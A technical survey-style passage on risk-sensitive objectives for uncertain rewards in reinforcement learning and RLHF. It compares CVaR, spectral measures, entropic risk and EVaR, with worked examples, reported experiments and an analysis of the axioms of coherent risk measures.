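In a study published in March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues apply spectral measures to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that a learned reward model scores highly. An existing variant, Safe RLHF, trains a reward model on people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on their judgements of harmfulness, then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The average can be low even when a few answers are very harmful, so Chittepu and colleagues control the whole distribution of costs.

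Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the costs of the model in training with those of a reference model, quantile by quantile. Higher costs are worse, so the weights now rise with q. RAD requires that

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

The weighted improvements must add up to at least κ, which Chittepu and colleagues set to 10. The left side counts only the quantiles where the new model is better, so the spectral measure of cost is guaranteed to fall by at least κ only if no quantile gets worse. Any deteriorations reduce the guaranteed fall by their weighted size, but the paper reports that they usually approach zero late in training.

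They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, three times with each of seven weightings, and compared the results with Safe RLHF and the supervised model they started from. They used the cost model to classify answers to held-out prompts as safe or unsafe. For HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, they used GPT-4o-mini to pick the less harmful of two answers.

| Weighting | Safe answers | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses |
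|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| VaR | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Wang | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% |
| Power | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting model. The CVaR version had lower tail costs than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, as we would expect from a measure that ignores all but the worst 10% of cases. Its answers also scored lower for helpfulness. The power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, and all three lowered the spectral measure they were trained on, but the linear version did not clearly lower its own. (The Wang weighting comes from insurance pricing and shifts the quantiles along a bell curve.)

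The differences from Safe RLHF are mostly small. On HarmBench, the CVaR version leads by about 4 percentage points, which is well within the variation between training runs, but the power version's 10-point lead is more convincing. RAD uses a different training algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the uniform version is a better baseline for judging the effect of the weights. The uniform version produced 92% safe answers, with a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, compared with a steady 97% for CVaR.

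RAD's cost distribution comes from sampling prompts and answers and scoring them all with one cost model, so it doesn't capture uncertainty about the reward. If that model assigns a low cost to some kind of harm, the harm won't show up in any quantile, and changing the weights won't help. The study also used this cost model to measure the share of safe answers, although HarmBench provided a separate check. The study does show that developers can train a language model against a chosen spectrum and that the choice affects its behaviour. To make the language model cautious about uncertainty in the reward, they would need several cost models, and would apply the spectrum to the set of average costs that the policy receives under them.

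### A tail made of few samples

A CVaR estimate depends mostly on the samples in the tail. In the machine-replacement study, a tail fraction of 0.01 and 2,000 samples leave 20 samples to determine each policy's CVaR. With the 20 samples in PG-BROIL, the chance of missing a hypothesis with a probability of 0.05 is 36%. An agent that missed such a hypothesis would estimate the CVaR of crossing, at a tail fraction of 0.10, as −40 or more instead of −270. If it also missed the −40 hypothesis, it would have no reason to take the detour.

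Larger samples help, but CVaR remains noisier than the mean. With 2,000 samples, the standard error for crossing at 0.10 is about 24, compared with 2.6 for the average return. CVaR therefore needs more samples for an accurate score, but not always for a reliable choice, because noise matters only if it can change the decision. An estimate of −270 give or take 24 clearly favours the detour, while an average of 5 give or take 2.6 leaves some doubt about the sign.

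The optimizer's curse applies here as it does to VaR, because the policy that scores best on a given list of reward hypotheses tends to be one that does badly under hypotheses the list happens to omit. The designer should again score the final policy on fresh samples.

The designer cannot determine which spectrum to use by drawing more samples. The axioms allow any spectrum that never gives better outcomes more weight than worse ones, from the plain average to something close to the worst case. In the crossing example, moving λ from 0.98 to 0.99 is enough to send the robot across. Javed and colleagues found that the best λ differed for each task, though λ hardly mattered at tail fractions of 0.2 or more. Chittepu and colleagues set the parameters of their spectra by hand and suggest that practitioners choose according to the stakes, with something like CVaR for medical advice and a milder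 weighting for a general assistant.

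## The case for entropic risk

CVaR and the other spectral measures weight a hypothesis by its rank among a policy's outcomes. The *entropic risk measure* weights it by how low the return is, and the weight rises exponentially as the return falls. With a degree of risk aversion θ greater than 0, a policy's score is

ρ_θ(π) = −(1/θ) · log E[ exp(−θ · J(π, R)) ]

The score approaches the average return as θ approaches 0 and the lowest return as θ grows. In the crossing example, the detour scores 0 for every θ. Crossing scores about +1.2 at θ = 0.0005, −3.2 at 0.001 and −210 at 0.01. The agent crosses if θ is below about 0.00065 and takes the detour if it is higher.

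### An adversary that pays for each shift

The same score comes out of a game against an adversary who tampers with the posterior. CVaR's adversary can multiply any probability by up to 1/α at no charge. The entropic adversary has no such cap, but changing the probabilities from p to q costs 1/θ times the *KL divergence*,

KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart. The adversary chooses q to make Σ qᵢJᵢ + (1/θ) · KL(q‖p) as low as possible.

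Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the result for the reward of a single chatbot answer, and the steps are the same for a policy's return. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one hypothesis to another cannot change the total. This requires Jᵢ + (1/θ) log(qᵢ/pᵢ) to be equal for all hypotheses, so

qᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−θJᵢ) / C, where C = E[ exp(−θ · J(π, R)) ]

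With these probabilities, the penalty is −Σ qᵢJᵢ − (1/θ) log C. Adding the expected return, Σ qᵢJᵢ, cancels the first term and leaves −(1/θ) log C, which is the entropic score.

At θ = 0.001, the adversary raises the probability of the −500 hypothesis from 5% to 8.2%. This lowers the expected return of crossing to −12.7, and adding the penalty of 9.5 for the shift gives a total of −3.2. At θ = 0.01, the penalty for the same shift is ten times smaller. The adversary then raises the probability to 91%, which lowers the expected return to −454 and incurs a penalty of 244.

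If the correct probabilities are q rather than the posterior p, the policy's expected return is at least its score minus KL(q‖p)/θ, so the designer's guarantee weakens gradually as the posterior gets worse. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proves a similar equivalence for agents planning over many steps. Minimising an expected exponential of total cost gives the same policy as planning against an adversary who can change the costs and the behaviour of the environment, but is penalised for those changes by their KL divergence.

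### Caution that respects independence

Taking a logarithm doesn't change which of two policies ranks higher. An agent that maximises the entropic score therefore maximises expected utility, with a utility of −exp(−θx) for a return of x. It satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which CVaR violates. In the earlier example of the steady and variable policies, an entropic agent would not change its choice after ruling out hypothesis 3, because that hypothesis adds the same amount to both policies' expected utilities.

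This is probably the best argument for entropic risk, since it allows caution without giving up the main theory of rational choice. The worry about double counting remains when rewards are already utilities. If the rewards are raw scores fitted to people's comparisons, the exponential is a guess at the curvature the scores lack, and a single parameter, θ, must set that curvature for both small and large losses.

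### What the variance leaves out

For small θ, the score has a simple expansion:

ρ_θ = mean − (θ/2) · variance + (θ²/6) · κ₃ − …

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the distribution has a long tail of bad outcomes. For a bell curve, κ₃ and all later terms are zero, so the mean and variance give the exact score. Many methods stop at the variance for other distributions too. For crossing, that approximation works only when θ is small:

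| θ | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic score | +1.2 | −3.2 | −210 | −470 |
| Mean minus (θ/2) · variance | +1.5 | −2.0 | −65 | −697 |

At θ = 0.01 the variance rule is far too lenient, because it does not account for the distribution's skew. At θ = 0.1 it is too harsh, since it gives crossing a score of −697 when the return under the worst hypothesis is −500. This happens because the variance penalty grows without limit as θ rises. The entropic score cannot fall below the lowest return, because it equals an expected return under some set of probabilities plus a term that is never negative.

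The variance rule can also lower an option's score when one of its possible rewards increases. Suppose the +50 hypothesis becomes +5,000 and nothing else changes. At θ = 0.001, the variance rule's score for crossing falls from −2 to about −1,050, while the entropic score rises from −3.2 to about +469.

*Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) includes a small test in which an agent chooses between three assets, maximising its average return while keeping its entropic score above a threshold. The first asset's return is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second's with mean 4 and standard deviation 6. The third never pays less than 1 and averages 3, but its long upper tail gives it infinite variance. A risk-neutral agent chooses the second asset, which has an entropic score of −12.2 at the paper's θ of 0.9.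 The entropic agent chooses the third, which a variance rule would reject at any θ.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Hahami and colleagues use the entropic formula to interpret how developers treat disagreement between reward models. In RLHF, developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the language model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model. When they have an ensemble of reward models, they must also combine several scores for each answer into one. Coste and colleagues (2024) tried the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Developers have mostly treated these as separate rules of thumb.

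Hahami and colleagues instead give each answer its entropic score over the ensemble:

- As θ approaches 0, this becomes the mean, because the adversary cannot afford to shift any probability.
- As θ grows without limit, it becomes the minimum, because shifting probability costs almost nothing.
- If the scores follow a bell curve, it is the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, so the variance rule is exact.

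Choosing between the three rules therefore means choosing θ and assuming a shape for the uncertainty. The paper illustrates the difference with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly while two flag it. With a large enough θ, the variance rule scores the answer lower than any of the ten models does, which no weighting of their scores could justify.

Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because these estimate the higher-order terms poorly. The variance estimate is also poor, with a typical error of about 71% for five models, and it is useful only if disagreement between the models reflects real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues warn that common training methods make this less likely by recording a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

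The paper presents no experiments, so its case rests on the derivation. The derivation scores each answer separately, which lets the adversary assign different probabilities to the reward models for each answer. Applying the measure to the policy's average reward, as in ρ(J(π, R)), would require the adversary to use the same probabilities for every answer and would be less pessimistic.

Hahami and colleagues set θ to 1/k, where k is the coefficient of the KL penalty. This fixes the weight on the variance at 1/(2k) and leaves the designer nothing further to tune. They say they do this for simplicity, and that θ and k play distinct roles and need not be linked. Linking them has some appeal, because a language model allowed to move further from its reference is more likely to produce answers that the reward models misjudge. But k reflects how far the developer wants the language model to move,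 and the argument doesn't show that this is the right measure of how much to distrust the rewards.

### A Bayesian derivation with the opposite sign

The paper also gives a second derivation, which recommends optimism. It follows a tradition that treats choosing actions as a problem of inference. After shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0, it interprets exp(r/k) as the probability that an answer with reward r is "optimal". Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward and converting back gives an effective reward of

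k · log E[ exp(r/k) ]

which is never below the mean. Suppose an answer is worth 0 or −2 with equal probability, and k is 1. The probabilities of being optimal are then 1 and 0.135. They average 0.568, which corresponds to a reward of −0.57. The mean reward is −1, and the entropic score is −1.43.

Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic version the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under that likelihood, when robustness is not a concern. The optimism comes from the likelihood, because exp(r/k) curves upwards and so a chance of a very good answer counts for more than an equal chance of a bad one. An agent that applies Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward instead uses the mean, −1, without adjusting it up or down. Bayes' rule alone therefore supports neither optimism nor pessimism. A designer who wants the pessimistic formula needs a separate argument for it, for example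 that the policy will exploit the reward models' errors.

### The meaning of θ depends on the units

At θ = 0.0005, an agent makes the crossing, which scores +1.2. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes only the units of the decision problem, but if θ stays the same, crossing scores about −712 and the agent takes the detour.

Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, state the general rule. For any positive c,

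ρ_θ(c · X) = c · ρ_{cθ}(X)

so multiplying the returns by 10 has the same effect on choices as multiplying θ by 10. The average, VaR and every spectral measure simply multiply their scores by 10, which leaves the ranking alone. That property is *positive homogeneity*, one of the axioms that define a coherent risk measure.

Some finance researchers see the absence of positive homogeneity as an advantage. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, find this axiom less compelling than the requirement not to penalise diversification, because it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable too. A trader might reasonably take a small stake in a venture and refuse one a thousand times bigger. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) adds that economists questioned the axiom from the beginning and cites evidence that people become more averse to risk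 when losses are large.

The crossing example shows the same pattern. At θ = 0.001, the agent does not cross if it must commit to one action, but if it can randomise, it crosses with a probability of about one third, for a score of +0.85. It does so because it is nearly risk-neutral about small exposures and crossing has a positive average. At θ = 0.01, it still crosses about 3% of the time. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.10 never crosses, because halving the exposure only halves its negative score.

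This defence assumes that rewards have a meaningful unit, such as dollars. Learned rewards often have no natural unit, since doubling every reward fits demonstrations of optimal behaviour equally well. A value of θ is then meaningless until the designer fixes a scale, for example by making the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1. If θ stays the same, changing the scale changes how cautious the agent is, even if nobody intended it. Setting θ to 1/k, where k is the KL penalty's coefficient, helps a little because k is in units of reward. A developer who rescales the rewards and adjusts k to match will therefore also adjust θ.

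### Entropic value-at-risk

*Entropic value-at-risk*, or EVaR, removes the dependence on units by replacing θ with a tail fraction α:

EVaR_α(π) = max over θ > 0 of { ρ_θ(π) + (1/θ) log α }

The formula comes from a standard inequality. For any θ, the probability that the return is at or below t is at most exp(θt) · E[exp(−θJ)]. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for t gives the expression in braces, so the return exceeds that value with probability at least 1 − α. EVaR uses the θ that maximizes this value, and is never higher than CVaR at the same tail fraction.

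EVaR limits how far the adversary can move from the posterior, instead of penalizing the move. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) describes EVaR as the worst expected value over all probability distributions whose KL divergence from the posterior is at most −log α. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies EVaR by 10 and changes no decision.

The tail fraction looks familiar, but it implies much more caution than the same number does for CVaR:

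| Tail fraction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR of crossing | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| CVaR of crossing | −500 | −270 | −90 | 0 |
| EVaR of crossing | −500 | −440 | −297 | −63 |

A CVaR agent crosses once the tail fraction is above 0.9, but an EVaR agent crosses only above about 0.999, because even a small budget lets the adversary noticeably raise the probability of −500. The difference is smaller for a normal distribution. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) gives EVaR in that case as the mean minus √(−2 log α) standard deviations. At α = 0.05, this is 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.06 for CVaR.

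Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti argue that EVaR also uses information that CVaR discards. If a policy improves only in cases outside the worst tail, CVaR stays the same, while EVaR usually rises. EVaR does not rise when the worst hypothesis has a probability of α or more, which is common with reward samples. The adversary can then put all the probability on that hypothesis, so EVaR equals the lowest return. With 20 equally likely samples and a tail fraction of 0.05, for example, EVaR, CVaR and the worst-case rule all give the same score.

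EVaR is convenient to compute. BROIL's linear program for CVaR needs an extra variable for every reward hypothesis, whereas the EVaR problem is smooth and convex, and has the same number of variables however many samples are used. In tests on investment portfolios, Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti found that EVaR and CVaR took similar amounts of time to optimise, but that EVaR was faster with larger samples.

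### RASR and its uncertain environments

Hau and colleagues use EVaR for planning over many steps. The policy with the best EVaR is also the best entropic policy for some value of θ, so their method, RASR, solves the entropic problem for a grid of θ values and keeps the policy with the highest EVaR. They prove how fine the grid must be to keep the loss below a chosen amount. Each entropic problem is fairly easy to solve because entropic risk allows exact planning one step at a time, using a smaller θ for later steps, where rewards are discounted more.

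They tested RASR on three standard planning problems. The table gives the EVaR of each policy at a tail fraction of 0.01.

| Method | River swimming | Population control | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic planning with θ fixed over time | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| CVaR over models only | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| CVaR over chance only | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Risk-neutral | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

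RASR handled both the river problem, where a small uncertainty matters a great deal, and the population problem, where a large one matters little. Most of the other methods were too bold in one or too timid in the other. Some of RASR's lead was guaranteed, since the table scores every policy by the quantity that RASR maximises. Hau and colleagues report that it also did better on both problems by VaR and CVaR, which is more persuasive.

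We can conclude little about uncertain rewards from these results. RASR's agents know the reward but are unsure how the environment behaves. Hau and colleagues also assume that the unknown model is redrawn at every step, so good and bad draws tend to offset each other, and the problem reduces to cautious planning with the average model. An unknown reward stays the same on every trip, so step-by-step planning with the average reward would give the wrong answer. The search over θ still works for a fixed list of reward hypotheses, and each entropic problem is then smooth in the visit weights.

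### Smoother training, similar results

For uncertain rewards, the closest evidence comes from Javed and colleagues, who tried the entropic measure in place of CVaR in PG-BROIL. With CVaR, the sharp edge of the tail had probably made training unstable at λ = 0. The entropic weight on hypothesis i has no such edge:

pᵢ · ( λ + (1 − λ) · exp(−θJᵢ) / E[ exp(−θJ) ] )

Entropic risk gave much the same results as CVaR. On a cart-balancing task, training was about as stable with either measure. In TrashBot, the best λ, the share of the objective given to the average return, was 0.7 with entropic risk and 0.8 with CVaR. In the navigation task, at λ = 0 and 0.2, the entropic robot cut through the edge of the grey region, which the CVaR robot had avoided entirely. This fits the entropic measure's tolerance for small exposures, although a single comparison can't rule out noise in training.

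So the smoother weights brought no clear benefit. The problem with units also appeared in the experiments, where Javed and colleagues used a θ of 0.001 for cart-balancing and 1 for TrashBot.

### Scores that depend on one hypothesis

Because of the exponential, a single hypothesis can determine the score. Under the absurd one-in-a-million hypothesis, the detour is worth −1,000. At θ = 0.01, this hypothesis lowers the detour's score to only −2.2, and the agent still takes the detour. At θ = 0.1, it lowers the score to −862, below the −470 for crossing, so the agent crosses. CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.10 avoids this mistake because it caps each probability.

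The entropic score is minus infinity if the distribution has a heavy enough lower tail. For example, reversing the sign of the returns on Russel and colleagues' third asset gives a policy that loses at least 1 and loses 3 on average. Its CVaR at 0.05 is about −22, but its entropic score is minus infinity for every θ, however small. Any policy that spends even 1% of its time on that asset gets the same score, so the agent cannot distinguish a little exposure from a lot. EVaR has the same problem because it uses the same exponential. Hahami and colleagues suggest switching to CVaR for such distributions.

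A finite list of reward samples always gives a finite score, but that score may be badly wrong. At θ = 0.01, the −500 hypothesis accounts for 91% of the expectation inside the logarithm. A set of 20 samples often misses this hypothesis, and the estimated score of crossing is then about +28 instead of −210. If the hypothesis appears twice, the estimate is about −274. With 2,000 samples the standard error falls to about 9, compared with 24 for CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.10. A rarer and worse disaster would require many more samples.

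The estimated score is also too high on average. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) reports that this optimistic bias can be significant even with many samples, especially for very cautious decision makers. Resampling from an ordinary fitted distribution did not correct it well enough. The paper instead fits distributions that account for the bias from missing tail events, for example by giving the tail its own component.

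More samples do not help with a hypothesis that has zero posterior probability. The KL penalty for raising a probability from zero is infinite, so neither the entropic adversary nor EVaR's can use that hypothesis. Ganguly and Křetínský tested this by giving a disaster zero probability and raising its loss from 50 to 1,000. EVaR did not change. Their alternative penalizes the adversary for how far it moves probability from one outcome to another, so the adversary can still give the disaster some probability, though at a large penalty. The alternative's score worsened by 807.5. Their work concerns uncertain environments. To use the idea for rewards, a designer would have to list the missing hypothesis and specify how far it is from the others.

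## Which axioms matter when the uncertain quantity is reward

Much of the disagreement over risk measures concerns *axioms*, general conditions that a sensible measure should satisfy. The best-known ones come from finance. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four and calls a measure *coherent* if it satisfies them all. The paper is about money, so arguments for its axioms may fail when the uncertain quantity is reward.

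### Six axioms

Let X and Y be the returns of two policies, with one number for each reward hypothesis, and let c be a constant.

- **Monotonicity:** if X ≥ Y under every hypothesis, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). Without it, an agent can prefer a policy that is worse whatever the true reward is.
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. Without it, adding the same constant to every return can change the agent's choice.
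- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(cX) = c · ρ(X) for c > 0. Without it, a change of units can change the choice.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). The name fits losses, for which the inequality points the other way. Without it, hedging can lower a policy's score, as it does with VaR.
- **Law invariance:** if X and Y have the same distribution, then ρ(X) = ρ(Y). Without it, the score depends on which hypotheses are bad, as well as on how bad and how probable they are.
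- **Comonotonic additivity:** if X and Y rise and fall together across the hypotheses, then ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Without it, an agent can get credit for hedging between policies that fail together.

A coherent measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Homogeneity and subadditivity together imply *concavity*, which finance papers call convexity because they measure losses:

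ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λ · ρ(X) + (1 − λ) · ρ(Y), for λ between 0 and 1

Some measures are concave without being subadditive, so the table lists the two separately.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation | Homogeneous | Subadditive | Concave | Law-invariant | Comonotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
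| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| CVaR and other spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mean minus standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give a similar table in which mean minus variance also fails translation invariance. That entry is wrong, because adding a constant raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, confirm that mean minus variance satisfies translation invariance and concavity.

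Its real fault is the failure of monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone show this with two robot controllers and four equally likely outcomes. Here are their costs as returns:

| Policy | Returns | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −2, −3, −4 | −2.5 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| B | −2, −2, −3, −4 | −2.75 | 0.6875 | −3.4375 |

Policy B is never better than A and is sometimes worse, but it gets the higher score because its returns vary less. An agent using this rule would give up reward in good cases to reduce that variation.

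Subtracting standard deviations from the mean, as Bajgar and colleagues did in their grid example, has the same fault. A policy that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting two standard deviations gives it a score of −0.5, so the agent prefers a policy that always returns 0, which never does better. This cannot happen when the returns are jointly normal, because one policy can then beat another under every hypothesis only by a fixed amount. It can happen with the skewed posteriors for which caution matters most.

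### What the axioms imply together

Artzner and colleagues showed that the coherent measures all have the same form. For each one there is a set Q of probability distributions over the hypotheses such that

ρ(X) = min over q in Q of Σ qᵢXᵢ

An agent with a coherent risk measure scores a policy by its lowest expected return over a set Q of reweighted beliefs about the reward. For expected reward, Q contains only the posterior. For the worst-case rule, it contains every distribution over the plausible hypotheses. For CVaR at level α, it contains the distributions that raise no hypothesis's posterior probability by more than a factor of 1/α.

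For a finite list of hypotheses, any concave and positively homogeneous function is the minimum of a family of weighted sums. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative and translation invariance makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities. If we drop homogeneity, each distribution q comes with a penalty, as in the entropic adversary's game. If we drop monotonicity, some weights can be negative. The variance rule can put a negative weight on a good outcome, which lowers a policy's score when that outcome improves.

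By the same duality that Grand-Clément uses for the worst-case rule, the theorem also implies that a coherent agent's best policy is optimal for one of the averaged rewards Σ qᵢrᵢ. So we could not distinguish a coherent agent from one that maximises expected reward with a more pessimistic posterior by observing a single decision.

Adding law invariance and comonotonic additivity narrows the coherent measures to the spectral ones. Majumdar and Pavone quote this result in the form

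ρ(X) = ∫ CVaR_α(X) ν(dα)

where ν spreads a total weight of 1 over the tail fractions. Every spectral measure is thus an average of CVaRs. The linear spectrum 2(1 − q), for example, averages CVaR over all tail fractions with weight 2α. The result holds for continuous posteriors and for equally likely samples. With a short list of unequal probabilities, law invariance excludes little, because few policies share a distribution of returns.

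Subadditivity prevents the spectrum from giving better outcomes more weight than worse ones. Without it, the weights could take any shape, including VaR's, which puts all the weight on one quantile. VaR's lack of subadditivity is why it can penalize hedging and why it ignores disasters beyond that quantile.

### A deposit for a robot

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use risk measures that satisfy all six axioms. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause, and they treat the size of that deposit as the robot's risk.

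Each axiom then follows from what a reasonable agency would do. If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit should be at least as large. A fixed extra cost of $100 should raise the deposit by $100. Two robots working together should need a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may make up for the other's failure. If they always do badly together, the deposit should equal that sum. The resulting measures are the spectral measures, which Majumdar and Pavone call *distortion risk metrics*. In *Distortion Risk Measures*, Amarante and Liebrich use the term more broadly, requiring only law invariance and comonotonic additivity, so their definition includes VaR.

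The argument depends on all costs being in money, a premise that Majumdar and Pavone state before the axioms. They contrast monetary costs with more abstract ones, such as the quadratic penalties engineers use to keep a machine on course. Most learned rewards are closer to those penalties than to money.

They also doubt whether the two axioms about adding outcomes apply to every task. A humanoid robot might have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from a target. It can't perform one of these subtasks without the other, so the sum of two separate deposits has no clear meaning. The same doubt applies to whole policies, because an agent can't fully follow two policies at once.

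### Which axioms survive without money

Translation invariance loses its usual interpretation. Foellmer and Weber describe risk as the amount of money that someone must add to a financial position to make it acceptable. A designer can't make a dangerous policy acceptable by adding reward to it, because reward points can't repair the damage when a robot drives into lava.

The axiom still matters, but for a different reason. The zero point of a learned reward is often arbitrary. Suppose an agent ranks policies by the average logarithm of their return, which violates translation invariance. It prefers a certain return of 10 to an even chance of 4 or 20. If we add 100 to every return, it prefers the even chance of 104 or 120 to a certain 110, even though the task hasn't changed. Translation invariance prevents such reversals when the added constant is the same under every hypothesis.

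Positive homogeneity matters more when the reward is uncertain. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, justify it with a change of currency. If a dollar is worth 0.94 euros, an insurance option that scores −$272 should score −€256. An agent whose reward is in dollars could avoid the conversion by always using dollars, but learned rewards often have no such unit. Some in finance object to the axiom because people may want more caution when more is at stake, but that objection applies only to rewards with a meaningful unit.

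These two axioms conflict with independence, which requires an agent to maximise the expected value of some utility function. If adding a constant to all returns never changes the agent's choices, that function must be linear or exponential. If rescaling never changes them either, only the linear function is left, and the agent is risk-neutral. A cautious agent therefore has to give up something:

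- CVaR gives up independence.
- Entropic risk gives up freedom from units.
- The logarithm gives up freedom from the zero point, and it also needs positive returns.

Blier-Wong and colleagues prove a version of this conflict for a broad family of risk measures that includes CVaR and entropic risk. When the reward's unit and zero point are both arbitrary, independence seems the easiest axiom to give up, which favours CVaR. If rewards are measured in dollars or lives saved, the case for the entropic measure is much stronger.

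Concavity doesn't depend on money at all. If an agent follows policy π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its return under every hypothesis r is

λ · J(π₁, r) + (1 − λ) · J(π₂, r)

Concavity guarantees that a mixture scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parts. It also keeps a search for the best policy from getting stuck at a merely local maximum.

This argument relies on averaging over the coin toss before applying the risk measure. Blier-Wong and colleagues distinguish between combining two outcomes in every state and picking one of them at random. In the earlier example of two uncertain regions, spending half the time in each has a CVaR of −51.1 at a tail fraction of 0.05, compared with −79.8 for one region alone. If the robot tosses a coin once and stays in whichever region comes up, ρ(J(π, R)) is still −51.1. But the robot's actual reward is +1 with probability 0.96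 and −100 with probability 0.04, just as without the coin, so its CVaR is −79.8. Mixing over many visits or many robots hedges the risk, but a single irreversible coin toss does not.

The case for applying law invariance to rewards is weaker than the axiom's popularity suggests. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh explain law invariance as independence from the names of events, so winning on heads should be worth as much as winning on tails. That is convincing for coins because we know their probabilities, but a reward posterior may mix probabilities the designer trusts with others that are little more than guesses.

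The designer in the earlier example doubts the probability of the −500 hypothesis, which brings the lowest expected return of crossing down to −0.5, so the agent takes the detour. If we swap the returns under the first two hypotheses, the −500 falls under the one whose 5% probability the designer trusts. The distribution of returns under the posterior is unchanged, but the lowest expected return is now 4.1 and the agent crosses. The rule is coherent and behaves reasonably, but it violates law invariance. Majumdar and Pavone say that law invariance should arguably hold in any robotics application, but a designer who trusts some parts of the posterior more than others has a good reason to abandon it.

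Violating comonotonic additivity seems the least serious failure. EVaR violates it, so it can value a mixture of two policies above the weighted average of their separate values even when both do badly under the same hypotheses, but it still satisfies monotonicity and concavity.

### Axioms that single out CVaR

The six axioms allow every spectral measure, from the average to the worst case. *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* (Wang and Zitikis, 2020) gives four that leave only CVaR, apart from a scale factor. Two are monotonicity and law invariance. A third, *prudence*, requires that if approximate returns converge to the true ones, their scores do not converge to a value above the true score.

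*No reward for concentration* strengthens comonotonic additivity. It concerns some stress event, such as a financial crisis. If two portfolios both have their worst results in that event, the score of the combined portfolio must equal the sum of their separate scores. VaR satisfies the other three axioms but not this one. The probability of the stress event becomes CVaR's tail fraction.

For a bank regulator this makes sense, since a bank whose assets all collapse in the same crisis has not really diversified. It is less convincing for a robot. Suppose two routes both return 0 under 90% of the posterior, and two hypotheses with probability 0.05 each make up the rest. One route returns −500 under the first hypothesis and −40 under the second, and the other route returns the reverse. If the robot divides its time equally between the routes, it gets −270 under either hypothesis. CVaR at a tail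 fraction of 0.10 is −270 for each route alone and for the even split, so by that measure the robot gains nothing by avoiding the −500. The linear spectrum slightly favours the split, which scores −51.3 compared with −52.5 for either route alone.

*Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls the axiom "arguably quite strong" and replaces it with a weaker aversion to concentration, which allows measures that depend on both the average and CVaR. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and a continuity condition again leaves only CVaR.

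Prudence also excludes the mixture of the mean and CVaR that BROIL maximises. A policy that returns k with probability 1/k, and 0 otherwise, has a mean of 1 however large k is, but as k grows it approaches a policy that always returns 0. An agent that gives any weight to the mean can therefore favour tiny chances of enormous rewards. Bounding the rewards in advance limits this problem.

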